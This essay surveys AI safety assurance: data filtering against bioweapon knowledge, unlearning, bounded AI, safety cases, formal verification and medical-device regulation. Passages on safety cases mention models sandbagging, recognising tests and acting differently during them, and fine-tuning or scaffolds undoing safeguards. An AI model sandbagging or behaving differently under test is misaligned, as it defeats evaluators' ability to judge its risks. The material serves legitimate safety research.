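If a model never reads about a subject, it may never learn enough about it to be dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology relevant to weapons. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per model. They trained one model on the full collection of text, and for the others they first removed documents that might teach that biology.

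Their filter had two stages. A program looked for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and passed more than 91% of documents straight away. A small language model then classified the rest to determine which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the program flagged, about 8% of the main collection. The researchers chose to remove too much because even a filter that catches 99% of a million harmful documents leaves 10,000 in the training data.

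The usual test in this field consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder test that never shows the model the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

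The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using about 300 million tokens of related scientific text over 10,000 training steps, but the models remained largely ignorant of it. By this measure, filtering withstood further training more than ten times as well as the best methods that developers apply after training. This is a strong result for models that anyone can download, since developers can't recall the copies. Someone with far greater resources might still overcome the filtering, because 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data.

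### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering can't help once a model has learned the dangerous material. Developers can instead try *unlearning*, further training intended to remove or suppress particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a leading method called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful subjects and leave it unchanged on others.

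Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering against people who could only send the model questions, but much worse against further training. Even training on ordinary encyclopaedia text soon made it ineffective, while the filtered models did not acquire the knowledge that filtering had kept out. A company could therefore remove the circuit-breaking safeguard by accident when it adapts a model to its own documents. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier explanation by Jain and colleagues, who found that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

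The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping they would resist the true version. They rewrote scientific papers with errors and mixed them into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and the models often scored higher on the tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given, and this weakness matters more for Mateusz's assistant. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models then did well because they could use the summaries, even though they had not been trained on the subject. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, and models with both safeguards resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one. But no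 model resisted attacks that combined further training with supplied text.

An assistant that searches the literature can find dangerous information that may be missing from its model's training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that where such information is easy to look up, the model adds little, because a person could find it without the model. That is less reassuring when the search is done by an AI agent that can combine hundreds of papers and act on them. The researchers also suggest a way to use this weakness in models that stay on a company's own computers. The company could train a model without the dangerous information and let only trusted users connect it to a restricted library.

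The experiment also used small models and tested what they knew, not what they could do. A much larger model might work out some missing facts from permitted ones. The same method would not remove every ability on Mateusz's list. The unwanted biology was concentrated in less than a tenth of the documents, but examples of persuasion appear throughout novels, advertisements, court records and ordinary conversation. Filtering out all of them would leave little text for a model to learn English from.

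Developers of biological models have also excluded data, such as the viral sequences left out of Evo 2's training set. This makes the released model less useful for work on those viruses, but O'Brien and colleagues' results are for text, so they don't show how much further training it would take to teach the missing material to a model that learns from DNA. Related organisms share many patterns in their DNA, so what Evo 2 learned from permitted sequences may make the missing ones easier to learn. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to researchers developing vaccines against those viruses.

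### Systems that reason as people do

Conjecture, a London AI safety company led by Connor Leahy, wanted to limit how a system thinks. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Engineers would assemble these systems from parts they understood, and the systems would follow the steps of human reasoning without copying the brain. The company used "Magic", much as Yudkowsky had, to mean computation that works without anyone knowing how. Its engineers would use as little of this as possible and record where it was.

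Conjecture hoped that such understanding would let engineers predict what a system could do and hold it to roughly human ability. Societies have long experience of managing people, and their laws rest on the implicit assumption that nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. A human-like system would also fail in familiar ways. Under the company's test for whether a system qualified, replacing the people in any organisation with such systems shouldn't greatly change how the organisation behaves.

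Cognitive Emulation and Mateusz's proposal would forbid different things. A good emulation of human reasoning would understand other people, which Mateusz's laboratory assistant must not do well. Mateusz would accept superhuman skill at chemistry from a network that nobody understands, as long as its effects had reliable limits. Conjecture said that Cognitive Emulation did not solve misuse, and that human thinking would probably not stay safe through unlimited self-improvement. Human-level skill also does not limit the number of copies, and a company that runs 100,000 copies of a competent engineer can do things that no single engineer could.

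The approach also had a commercial weakness, which Conjecture partly acknowledged. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, is far stronger than Deep Blue and needed much less human work on the details of the game. Building understandable parts by hand is slower, and Conjecture expected its competitors to keep racing for power and generality.

*Cognitive Emulation*, on Conjecture's website, describes a more practical version, in which developers train language models for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly among other components. Leahy (2024) reported in *Conjecture* that the company had grown from 7 people to 20. That December, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out plans for 2025 and beyond. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was ending, and he joined ControlAI, which campaigns against the development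 of superintelligence.

Conjecture was a small company, and its end is weak evidence about whether its idea was sound. In 2023 it kept most technical details private because of the race among developers, and this secrecy made the idea harder for others to test. One reader warned at the time that the work was so separate from other safety research that it would matter only if the company succeeded spectacularly.

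### The evidence of early 2025, seen from late 2026

Mateusz argued that AI systems already had some limits that developers hadn't needed to impose. In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, even after someone explained how. Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, failed to add four-digit numbers, which GPT-4o did easily. Language models also had little effect on the economy in the two years after GPT-4, partly because fitting one into a business took so much work. Mateusz concluded that general knowledge did not yet bring general ability, but warned that this might change.

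The economic part of this evidence is out of date. Zvi reports in *AI #190* that Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue measures what customers paid, which may be more or less than they gained, but it no longer fits the view that businesses can barely use the technology. Christiano describes mathematics as a field that AI has already automated.

The models are still better at some tasks than others. Zvi reports that their writing still needs work. In *AI #194*, he judges Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's new model of November 2026, the best choice for the hardest tasks but not clearly the best for everyday use. He also mentions in that post that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. In *AI #195*, he reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on one general index of ability and trails it by three points on another.

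These gaps do little to help Bounded AI, because they are not in the abilities that need to be limited. In the example with chemistry and manipulation, the zone exists only if *y* stays low, and writing dull prose does not keep a system's *y* low. The abilities that Mateusz most wanted to withhold are now among the stronger ones. Language models persuade better than skilled people do, and a group used ChatGPT to build a complete chain of attacks on the Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 reward for it. Leading general-purpose models now combine such skills with mathematics and programming.

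A poor score is also weak evidence of a limit. GPT-6 Astra may do badly at safety research because it lacks the skill, or because something in its training keeps it from using a skill it has. Its abilities are bounded only if it lacks the skill, since a better scaffold or a little more training could let it use one it already has.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, has held up better as an example. It has removed a bottleneck in some biological research, and it did not have to learn to persuade people or break into computers to do so. Mateusz calls it a proof of concept for Bounded AI, and speculates that a bounded design might also use resources more efficiently because developers can concentrate on what the task needs.

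But AlphaFold is a passive tool, so its success doesn't test the part of the proposal that lets a system act. Mateusz claims only that it won't cause an existential catastrophe "on its own". People can use its predictions to help or harm, and a general-purpose agent can call AlphaFold as one of its tools, in which case the agent's limits are the ones that matter. AlphaFold also solves a clearly defined problem whose answer can be checked. The drug-hunting assistant has to read, plan, program and fix its own mistakes, and nobody has yet shown that a system can do all of that while its other abilities are kept low.

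## What evidence could show that a bounded system is capable and safe

Mateusz writes that, to be widely adopted, a Bounded AI has to be "shown to be sufficiently capable and safe", which he says is generally not the default. Restricting a system's abilities doesn't guarantee that it will still be useful or that the restrictions will hold. He could mean that buyers will reject a bounded system until they see such evidence, or that they should.

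The evidence for the prediction is mixed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer some support in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined about 50 kinds of software that predict what individuals will do, such as who will commit a crime. Most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. They say safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave outside its tests.

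But buyers have also accepted weak evidence. Hospitals used a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, though mostly infrequently. But Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for a leading general model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

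These examples count against the prediction but not against the norm, since buyers can adopt things they shouldn't. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defends a version of the norm, arguing that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. If customers demand such evidence only for bounded systems and buy general ones without it, the demand will hold back the systems meant to be safer.

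### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

A developer has to show that the same version of a system, with the same limits in place, is both capable and safe. Safety tests alone can't show this, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" would pass most of them but would be useless.

Suppose a drug-design tool proposes 100 molecules, of which ten would make good medicines. A filter then blocks 60 of the 100 as possibly toxic, including eight of the good ones. If the developer measures capability with the filter off and safety with it on, both reports may be accurate, but a buyer who reads them will expect ten good medicines when the filtered tool provides only two.

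Evidence of capability can also count against safety. If a tool scores well at predicting toxicity, for example, that is also evidence that it could help someone find a poison. A laboratory assistant that fails every programming test is unlikely to break into other computers, but it may also be unable to run the laboratory's instruments. This conflict is smaller when the harm requires an ability that the job doesn't. AlphaFold doesn't need to be persuasive to predict protein structures, so failing a test of persuasion wouldn't make it less useful.

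Test scores can also exaggerate how useful a system is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor say the score reveals very little about its ability to practise law. The exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, while much of a lawyer's work requires judgement that is hard to mark. They think the only sure way to measure usefulness is to build the product and try it with professionals in realistic conditions.

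Even good evidence that a system is capable and safe doesn't settle whether its benefits justify its risks. Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of their safety case because they assume that someone else has already weighed them when deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### How many clean tests are enough

The simplest evidence of safety is a long series of tests without a failure. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

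(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

The actual rate may be far below the bound, but the tests can't show that it is. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, 3 million tests will take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Another program could judge the answers, but someone would then have to measure how often it misses a failure. If one of the *n* tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. A developer who repairs the fault has a new system and must start the count again or argue that the repair changed nothing else.

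Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. The qualifier is needed because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without an intervention. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below three per million miles.

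A developer can establish a low upper bound on the failure rate with fewer tests by combining safeguards. Suppose 3,000 tests without a miss show that one filter misses fewer than one dangerous answer in 1,000, and another 3,000 show the same for a second filter. If the filters fail independently, the pair should miss fewer than one in a million. But if the second filter misses a tenth of the dangerous answers that get past the first, the pair could miss as many as one in 10,000.

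### When use differs from the tests

All these bounds assume that the tests resemble later use. Suppose the tests cover 99% of what people will ask, and the system fails on one in a million of those questions. If it fails on 1% of the remaining questions, the overall failure rate is about one in 10,000. A billion uses would then produce about 100,000 failures instead of the 1,000 expected from the tests.

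Epic's sepsis tool shows how a system can perform better in tests than in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In the test records, these prescriptions revealed many of the sepsis cases. But a warning is useful only before the doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no prescription yet.

Deploying a system can also change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, so the test miles would no longer represent real driving conditions. Attackers create an even larger difference between testing and use because they look for questions that the testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

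*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this kind of change from "black swans", inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour but are so rare that testing misses them. More tests of the same kind will eventually turn up a black swan, but they may never reveal a failure that occurs only in conditions the testers left out. Testers can cover some of those conditions by attacking the system or by running it in simulations with randomly varied settings. Neither method helps with a system that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

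### Arguing that a system can't do the harm

A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a certain harm, instead of estimating how often it will. Clymer and colleagues illustrate four kinds of safety argument with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (*inability*), in jail (*control*), or someone who doesn't steal (*trustworthiness*), or the head of the security service may say that the diamond is safe (*deference*). The case for bounded AI relies mainly on inability and control.

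An inability argument has six steps.

1. Experts list the ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm.
2. They design harmless proxy tasks that any system able to cause the harm should be able to do.
3. The system fails these tasks, even after extra training on them.
4. The extra training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as people use it.
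6. The experts are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers would be.

The conclusion depends on all six steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole argument has only about a 74% chance of holding. The chance of disaster is much lower than the remaining 26%, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. But Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, and an argument this uncertain can't support a figure that low on its own.

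Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, applied this approach to cyberattacks. One claim in their template is that a model can't help a technical person without security training attack essential services, such as power or water. The proxy tasks are practice exercises in which the model must find and exploit flaws in software. The model passes the safety test if it doesn't raise the person's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. The template also lists *defeaters*, reasons the evidence may not support the claim. One is that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly.

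A model can also fail a task it is able to do. The evaluators may have written poor prompts or withheld a useful tool, or the model may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The usual remedy is to train the model on examples of people doing the task. Clymer and colleagues considered this the best available method, but warned that researchers don't have a good understanding of when it works. The model may be able to do the task only in a way the examples don't show.

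Later scaffolds are a particular problem for the fifth step. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the attack in about 1% of attempts, so evaluators might conclude that the model can't carry it out. Someone then writes a scaffold that checks each step and lets the model retry a failed step once. If retries also succeed 80% of the time, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole attack 44% of the time.

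Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the task. In this example, the model would complete a five-step version 33% of the time, and the evaluators should take that as a sign that it is close to being dangerous. Developers can also watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model if one appears, but this works only if nobody else has a copy.

Inability arguments may not last long for general systems. Clymer and colleagues rate them as practical and potentially strong, but doubt that they could apply to an AI capable of automating half of all intellectual work, since such a system would probably have dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that developers will eventually have to show that dangerous abilities won't lead to unacceptable harm. An inability argument could last longer for a bounded system that,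 like AlphaFold, can improve at its job without gaining the dangerous ability. But where the job requires that ability, as in drug design, the developer needs a control argument based on filters, restricted access and monitoring.

Any safety case can omit a danger that its writers never considered, and its reviewers may not notice the omission. Clymer and colleagues therefore want outside experts to write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, and want reviewers to read it alongside the safety case. The idea comes from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases so that people would concentrate on finding possible failures.

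### Proving that a system stays within its limits

Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for the most capable systems. They propose *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a family of methods with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
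- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For example, the specification for a heating plate in an automated laboratory might be that the plate must stay below 80°C. In the world model, the heater raises the temperature by at most two degrees between readings, the plate never warms up while the heater is off, and the thermometer is wrong by at most one degree. A small controller turns the heater off whenever the thermometer shows 75°C or more, whatever the AI running the experiment has asked for.

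The heater can be on only if the last reading was below 75, so the true temperature at that moment was below 76. The temperature can't rise by more than two degrees before the next reading, so a plate that starts cool always stays below 78. This proof covers every possible sequence of requests, which no number of tests could do, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. But if the thermometer comes loose and reads 20 degrees too low, the plate can overheat even though the proof is correct.

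Engineers have used this approach on real systems whose workings they know well. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Its teams built software from formally verified components, including seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including in tests on a helicopter able to carry people. Verification was practical because the world model mostly had to describe how a computer carries out instructions. It is also much easier to prove that one program can't read another's memory than to prove that a piece of advice will never hurt anyone.

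Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for world models starts with no model and includes learned simulators that nobody can inspect, models that experts have fully checked, and models that provably follow from the laws of physics. If the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a perfect proof will meet its specification over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability falls to 37% after 1,000 steps.

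### Criticism and progress since 2024

Most of the criticism concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. He doubts that, even with such rules, anyone could collect good enough data on starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher, makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares one biological proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

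Dalrymple and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They write that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data. They reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Where people are hard to predict, the model can include a range of possible behaviors, and the verifier can check the system against all of them. This makes the proof more reliable, but if the range is wide enough, almost any useful action the system could take would fail the check.

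DNA synthesis illustrates what the two sides disagree about. Dalrymple and colleagues count a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier near-term projects. Proving that a machine rejects every sequence on a list is a problem about software and hardware, whereas proving that the sequences it accepts are harmless is a problem about biology. Wittmann and colleagues' altered proteins showed how wide the gap can be between rejecting listed sequences and accepting only harmless ones.

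Proof has other limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a theorem that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once the behaviours are complex enough. A proof about a particular case may still be possible, so a developer can build systems simple enough to verify, though they would probably be less capable. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) adds that a proof protects people only if its mathematical model matches the system the developer releases. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that a certificate shows that an action meets the written rule, but not that the rule captures what people mean by safety.

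Progress has been faster for software than for the physical world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed guaranteed safety as a priority but noted that verifiable world models remained hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work on learned world models whose error researchers can measure. That error could supply the ε in the calculation above, provided it stays the same in use. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions are not enough for safety, because errors in a system's memory, planning or control can also lead to unsafe decisions.

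Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the largest test of the idea, a £59 million programme led first by Dalrymple and later by Nora Ammann. The programme aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in fields where mistakes are dangerous, but it changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving faster than he had expected, so there was less reason to pay for specialised ones. The programme moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and funded eight on cybersecurity instead.

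Ammann still hopes to extend the work to power grids and medical devices, and ARIA did not conclude that guarantees for physical systems are impossible, but for now there will be less evidence about these harder cases. The original plan also aimed for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper, which Ammann now considers less likely.

The same advances may make verification easier. Proofs about software have always taken a great deal of expert labour to write, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could do much of it. People don't have to trust the agent that wrote a proof, because a small, well-tested program can check it. As Ammann says, they then have to concentrate on the specification and the assumptions, because a mistake in either would make even a correct proof misleading.

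### Approving a model or approving a use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an ability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, an attacker preparing phishing emails might ask a model to find public information about an employee and, in a separate request, to write a persuasive email. Marketing staff make the same requests every day. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the answers, but the model receives only the separate requests.

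The same failure rate can be acceptable in one use and not in another, and tests of the model alone can't show how it will be used. A translation model that gets one sentence in 1,000 wrong is good enough for restaurant menus, but it could kill someone if a hospital relied on it for drug doses.

A certificate that a model is safe may leave out most of what a buyer needs to know. Useful evidence would describe a particular use, including who may ask questions, which other software the model can reach, who checks the answers and what happens when one is wrong. For example, a hospital could use a translation model safely if a pharmacist who reads both languages checked every dose. A change to any of these conditions could make the evidence out of date, even if the model stayed the same.

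The argument works less well for models that anyone can download. The developer can't hold strangers to an approved use, so evidence from one careful hospital is a poor guide to what other people will do. An inability argument is more helpful here because its conclusion is that the model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting. A model that can't do arithmetic or write code is nearly unable to plan a cyberattack, whoever has it. For such models, safety against a particular harm is nearly a property of the model, although future scaffolds could still change the result.

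### Evidence for a drug-candidate tool

Suppose a drug company has a tool that proposes molecules. It learned only from molecular structures and laboratory results, and it runs on the company's own computers. Chemists choose which molecules to make, and a robot makes them on the heating plate described above.

To show that the tool is capable, the company could make 100 molecules that the tool proposed and 100 that chemists chose in their usual way, then have laboratory staff test them all without knowing which are which. Because the test uses real molecules, errors in the tool's own scoring can't inflate its results. The toxicity filter should be on when the tool proposes molecules, since that is how the chemists will use it.

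Showing that it is safe takes several kinds of evidence, because each method catches different harms.

| Possible harm | Repeated tests | Inability argument | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug has a common side effect | Yes, in clinical trials | No | No |
| A drug has a rare side effect | Often only after wide use | No | No |
| Someone uses the tool to design a poison | In part | No | Only for listed molecules |
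| Someone uses the tool to attack computers | In part | Yes | No |
| The heating plate overheats | In part | No | Yes, if its assumptions hold |

The 3/*n* rule explains why a drug trial can detect common side effects but miss rare ones. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain reaction, that reaction probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in such a trial, but it would harm about 100 people if a million took the drug.

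Poisons are the hardest case. The tool has to predict toxicity, so the company can't use an inability argument. A verifier could prove that the software never releases a molecule whose *predicted* toxicity is above a set limit, but the prediction may be wrong. The company could also have experts try to get a poison past the filter. If 300 independent attempts fail, the chance of success is probably below 1% per attempt. But if the chance is just below 1%, someone who tried 500 times would still almost certainly succeed. Limiting the number of questions and checking who asks them would therefore add more protection than another few hundred tests.

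Clinical trials also protect only the people the company is trying to make a medicine for. Someone who steals a copy of the tool to look for a poison won't run a trial, and can switch off the filter. To assess that risk, the company needs evidence about its computer security as well as about the tool.

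## Rules that require proof before wide adoption

A drug company must give regulators trial evidence before selling a new medicine, but no regulator has to approve the AI tool that proposed the molecule. Other rules require evidence about the AI system itself. These rules differ in who produces the evidence, who judges it, and whether people may use the system in the meantime. American medicine has long had such rules, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995.

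### Routes to the American market

The FDA classifies devices as low, moderate or high risk, and the class largely determines what the maker has to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three routes for devices that need review before sale.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | That the two are "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance |
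| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | That the device is itself safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness |

*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) found that about 94% of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in December 2025 had come through the 510(k) route. By September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

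The 510(k) route doesn't require a trial on new patients. A company can run its software on stored scans and show that it performs about as well as an earlier product, which may never have had a clinical trial either. Small losses in accuracy could then add up. If each new product could be one percentage point less accurate than the last and still count as equivalent, accuracy could fall by ten points after ten such steps, even though every maker had met the standard.

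Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for published evidence on every AI device authorised up to December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness, and most of the others measured accuracy. The search may have missed some trials because it relied on links in the FDA's summaries. Some devices, such as software that only measures the size of an organ, don't need a trial of survival. But a hospital choosing among these products usually can't find out whether patients do better with them.

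The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts from review certain software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided that the professional can independently check the basis for each recommendation. The exemption is close to Karnofsky's argument that a tool is safe because a person reads its report and decides, and it has the same weakness. Sources that a doctor can check may still mislead, as CORA's sometimes did.

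Review also has to cover software that changes after it goes on sale. The FDA normally requires a new submission for a significant change. Since 2022, a maker has been able to submit a plan describing which changes it will make and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without another review if it follows the plan.

### What studies of recalls found

If weak evidence lets bad devices through, devices without clinical testing should fail more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked this for 950 AI devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times, including 109 times for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjustment for company type, year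 and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference among 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of this difference may have other causes. For example, makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjusting for such factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it didn't. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the true difference could be zero.

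Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company that watches its product closely will find more faults than one that doesn't, and a device that gives poor advice may stay on sale for years if no one notices. The two studies support asking for clinical evidence, but they don't show how many recalls it would prevent.

Ren and colleagues' most useful result for tool AI is that regulators had received reports of usage problems with 31 devices, including use that the maker hadn't expected. Makers had recalled 12 of those devices. Testing software on stored scans can't reveal such problems, because nobody is using the software to treat a patient.

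### A sepsis tool in half the country's hospitals

Many hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis predictor before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. Many American hospitals already used Epic's electronic record systems, so the company could offer them the predictor as an add-on, and it did so without FDA review. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test on their own hospital's patients.

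Abulibdeh and colleagues report that more than half of American hospitals had by then deployed the tool, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. If seven in every 100 patients had sepsis, the tool would raise 18 alerts, of which about two would be correct, and miss the other five cases. Staff would have to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

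Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. That year the FDA issued guidance that treated software giving a risk score for a specific disease as a medical device. In 2024 the agency authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, through the De Novo route.

An earlier FDA review might not have caught the fault. A reviewer who accepted a test on similar stored records would have seen the same misleadingly good result, because antibiotic prescriptions would have revealed many of the cases there too. Independent testing in a few hospitals would have cost much less than installing the tool in thousands, and customers could have demanded that testing even without a law.

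### Looser rules and a new proposal in 2026

In January 2026 the FDA narrowed what it reviews. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a lawyers' account of the change, explains that the agency used to count software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it won't enforce the rules against such software when only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption.

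Some risk scores can also be used without FDA review, such as an estimate of a patient's future risk of heart trouble based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours still needs review, because a doctor in a hurry has less chance to check it. A sepsis alarm would probably need review for the same reason. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance doesn't specify where the cutoff falls between 24 hours and the distant future.

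The FDA also issued new guidance on wellness products, under which a wristband that estimates blood pressure can avoid review if its maker presents it as a wellness product, makes no medical claims and meets several other conditions. The next day, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

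In August the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the proposed approach would base the level of scrutiny on a device's medical importance and how independently it works. Before sale, a device would go through a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors, with written benchmarks followed by confirmation in clinical use. The maker might also have to monitor the general model its product is built on, since another company could change that model. The FDA is seeking comments on the paper, which doesn't set policy.

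American medical device rules would come closer to the debate over tools and agents if they took autonomy into account. But they apply only to products that their makers intend for medical use. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Doctors can still put a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot, and experiments have shown that some doctors will accept its mistakes.

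### High-risk uses in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also classifies most systems by their intended purpose, but it covers many more fields. Its list of high-risk uses includes choosing job applicants, judging who gets a loan, marking exams and running essential services such as the electricity supply. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, can also count as high-risk.

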